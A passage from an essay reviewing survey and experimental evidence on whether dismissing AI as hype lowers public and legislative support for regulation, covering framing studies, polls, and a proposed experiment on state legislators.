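| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

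The optimistic and pessimistic statements both said AI would transform the economy, but they moved people's views in opposite directions. The effect depended on whether people expected the change to hurt. This is a problem for the inaction argument, which assumes that believing AI is powerful leads people to support regulation.

None of the statements called AI hype, so dismissing AI could still lower support for rules. The pessimistic statement also recommended protective policies, so some readers may simply have agreed with a politician who sounded sensible.

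The survey included petitions to measure whether people would act on their opinions. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only about 3% did so when given the link at the end. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows only what people said they would do. The gloomy statement made people want intervention more, but it did not make them more likely to say they would sign.

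The effect on opinion did not last either. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, they found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. With this smaller sample, they could have missed a remaining effect of a few points. There had also been a lot of political news since, including Trump's election and the fall of the German government. But laws take years to pass, so the argument that calling AI hype discourages regulation depends on beliefs that last longer than two months.

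### Which kinds of text change minds

Critics of AI hype often complain about language that makes software sound human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes people's views of AI. They gave Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems in two versions. One version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", for example, while the other mentioned the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference right after people read the articles, though years of reading such language might have more effect.

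Another 97 people did change their minds after reading articles that warned of catastrophic risks. They thought less well of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The experiment did not include questions about support for laws, but these answers suggest that alarm could influence which laws people want, since someone who loses faith in safety testing has less reason to support a law that requires it and more reason to support a ban. The warnings did not lead people to hold developers more responsible for harm. The participants answered before and after reading, with no comparison group of their own, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

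Part of the reverse argument, made by critics such as the AI Now Institute, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found that people who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to present dangers. This is good evidence about the public's attention, but it doesn't show whether officials with limited time can attend to both.

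### Using a chatbot before giving an opinion

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment on using AI rather than reading about it. In July 2023 the researchers recruited 1,041 British adults of working age who had ChatGPT accounts. They randomly encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Everyone did three office-style tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone about AI, jobs and government.

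Participants who had used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to agree that the government should limit some forms of it. They were more likely to expect to benefit from AI, and no more afraid of losing their jobs. Yet they supported social policies more, especially government-provided training, and described themselves as more left-wing. Haslberger and colleagues think that using AI made people feel secure themselves but worry about others it might displace.

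This is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to showing people AI's abilities directly, and its result on support for limiting AI went against the inaction argument. The rise in support for training fits the narrower claim that beliefs about AI affect which rules and programmes people want. But improving someone's email shows them that AI is useful, and a demonstration of Mythos breaking into a company's network might have had the opposite effect. The experiment is also more than three years old. Its subjects all had accounts already, so ChatGPT may have surprised them less than it would have surprised others.

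### Officials before and after ChatGPT

Legislators and other officials matter more to the inaction argument than the general public does, but there is less evidence about them. The best-known figures come from *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after the release.

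| Local officials who said the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. The 18-point rise in support for regulation is much too large to be due to chance, since sampling alone would usually make two surveys of this size differ by less than six points. Kagan-Kans would expect such a rise when officials see that AI is real.

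The evidence doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, because other things happened in the same year. Newspapers gave AI far more attention, well-known researchers called for a pause in training the largest models, and other governments started drafting laws. Officials may also have become more suspicious of technology companies in general.

To tell how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT, researchers would need a comparison, such as the same officials' support for regulating social media. Suppose that support had risen from 50% to 62% over the same year. That would suggest a general change of mood about technology, and would leave only about six of the 18 points for anything specific to AI. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences, though they think it reasonable to expect further jumps in support as AI advances.

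Even if ChatGPT caused the whole rise, it might not have done so by convincing officials that AI was capable. They may have read about its mistakes and wanted protection from an unreliable product, which is close to Marcus's reason for wanting rules. Or AI may have become a topic that officials were expected to have an opinion on.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey of state legislators conducted before ChatGPT existed, beginning in December 2021. Of the legislators who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly. So their support for regulation did not depend on having seen ChatGPT. But only 129 of the 7,355 offices that received the survey took part, and those who answered may care more about AI than their colleagues.

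The parties disagreed about how AI should be governed. Among the Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of the Republicans, most of whom preferred something looser. Jacobson and colleagues found the same split in legislatures. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties backed a requirement that employers tell applicants when AI reviews their interview videos. Two years later, some Republicans opposed a requirement to report the race of applicants whom AI had screened. Legislators' views about the size of government, which they held before they had any opinion about AI, seem to explain these votes better than their beliefs about what the software could do.

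### Which people support regulation

Surveys that question people once can show which beliefs go together. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI, or who trusted the government, were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies, or AI itself, were less likely to support these measures.

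Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. On average, people in every country clearly supported regulation. Support was again higher among people who saw AI as a high risk, and it was also higher among people who knew more about AI. Unlike in the American survey, trust in technology companies made no significant difference. This may be because agreeing that AI "requires regulation" is a much weaker commitment than supporting a ban.

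Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied randomly in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could work out how much each feature affected the choice. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was weaker among people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs, who are probably closer to the people who write laws.

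The link between knowledge and support is the strongest evidence for the inaction argument in these surveys, since it suggests that people who understand AI better want more rules. But people who already worry about AI may read more about it, so the worry could come before the knowledge. Distrust of big companies could also lead someone both to call AI risky and to want it regulated. Changing that person's mind about AI's abilities would then do little to change their support for regulation.

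People also mean different things by "risk." One person may think AI is risky because it is capable enough to break into a power grid, and another because it is not capable enough to judge benefit claims reliably. If both want rules, both would add to the correlation between perceived risk and support for rules, so the correlation cannot show that people want rules because they believe AI is capable.

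Outright disbelief may be rare among the public. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024 and classed about 11% as sceptics who expected neither great benefits nor great harm from AI. Only 28% expected machines that could do every kind of job as well as people. Yet 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, even though such machines should be able to do most human jobs. Many people don't have settled views about AI's future, which may be why reading one text can briefly change their answers.

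### Is public belief the obstacle?

Majorities in the United States already want rules for AI, so the argument that calling AI hype discourages regulation matters less there than it would in a country where people were split on the question.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Given the choice, 78% preferred mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, and 8% preferred no regulation. Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, which the White House had been trying to do since December 2025. These numbers need some caution because the institute campaigns for safety rules and the respondents had signed up for online surveys. The institute's description of the standards also mentioned bioweapons and AI evading human control, which would make most people more reluctant to reject them.

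The institute tested how much its wording mattered by asking about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. On another question, 57% would have banned a local data centre when the alternative was one without AI rules, compared with 38% when the alternative was one with safety rules.

Pollsters without the institute's agenda also found majorities in favour of government action. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A University of Southern California survey found that most people wanted more regulation and that distrust of large technology companies crossed party lines (Millman,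 *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026).

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, while only 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted more, as did AI's heaviest users. The British experiment found that using ChatGPT made people less keen on limits, but evidently people can like the tools and still want rules for the companies that make them.

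Public belief that AI is fake is probably not the main obstacle to regulation in the United States. The majority for standards is already larger than the majorities behind many laws, and it would grow by only eight points if every voter who prefers no regulation changed their mind. Most of those voters may not even think AI is weak.

A better explanation is that people who want rules do not push hard for them. Navigator Research found that people still ranked inflation and the economy above AI, and the Associated Press poll found little confidence in either party to manage the technology. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties have little to gain from making AI a defining issue, since most voters hold moderate views and nobody yet knows who will win or lose from it. Legislators risk few votes by ignoring a popular but low-priority demand, but may face heavy advertising at the next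 election if they defy a well-funded industry.

Dismissing AI as hype could still make people care less about regulating it. A voter who thinks AI is a fad may tell a pollster that it needs regulation and then never think about it again. Polls so far give little support to this weaker form of the inaction argument, since AI has become a higher priority for voters during years when sceptics were prominent. Nobody has measured whether this would have happened faster without them.

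National polls would also miss the influence of a few advisers who dismiss AI, so researchers would have to study the people who work on legislation.

### The missing experiment

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). They randomly chose some to receive a story about AI, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others to receive either neutral expert information or just a description of the organisation that sent the email. The stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the description alone, and the expert information worked about as well.

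The experiment counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on a link, or registered for or attended an online seminar, so it shows what gets their attention but not what changes their votes. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, came closer to lawmaking by randomly assigning state legislators to receive research about pending bills.

A direct test of the inaction argument could combine the two designs. Researchers would randomly divide legislators and their policy staff into three groups and brief each one. The first briefing would cover what the best AI systems can do, with test results and a live demonstration. The second would be based on a published article that calls AI hype, and it would name the author, since researchers should not trick people who write laws. The third would be on a different subject.

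Researchers would first check whether the briefings had changed beliefs, for example by asking how long a task AI will be able to complete in a year. Then they would ask about rules that make sense mainly if AI is powerful, such as testing models before release, and rules that make sense even if it is not, such as letting people challenge automated decisions. The competing arguments predict different results.

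| Argument | Effect of the capability briefing, compared with the dismissive one, on support for testing models | Effect on support for challenging automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction argument, broad version | Higher | Higher |
| Narrower version: doubt changes which rules people want | Higher | About the same |
| Reverse argument | Lower, as officials worry about losing a race | Lower |

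Survey answers would not be enough, as the petitions showed. The researchers should also track which bills each legislator sponsors and votes for over the next session. Those records are public, so the study could include legislators who ignore the follow-up survey. If only 2% replied, as in 2021, each group would contain about 50 people, and the survey could reliably detect only differences of nearly 30 points or more. With public records, each group could contain more than 2,000 legislators, though the number would be lower in practice because only some states would have a suitable bill pending.

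Getting legislators to pay attention would be the hardest part of such a study. As with Menon and Zhang's forecasts, a briefing that few people absorbed would barely move the group's average, and even a study of every state legislature might miss the effect. Meeting legislators in person would help, but the researchers could reach fewer of them. Legislators also talk to each other, so a briefing given to one may influence a colleague in another group. Assigning whole legislatures to the same briefing would solve that problem but leave only 50 states to compare.
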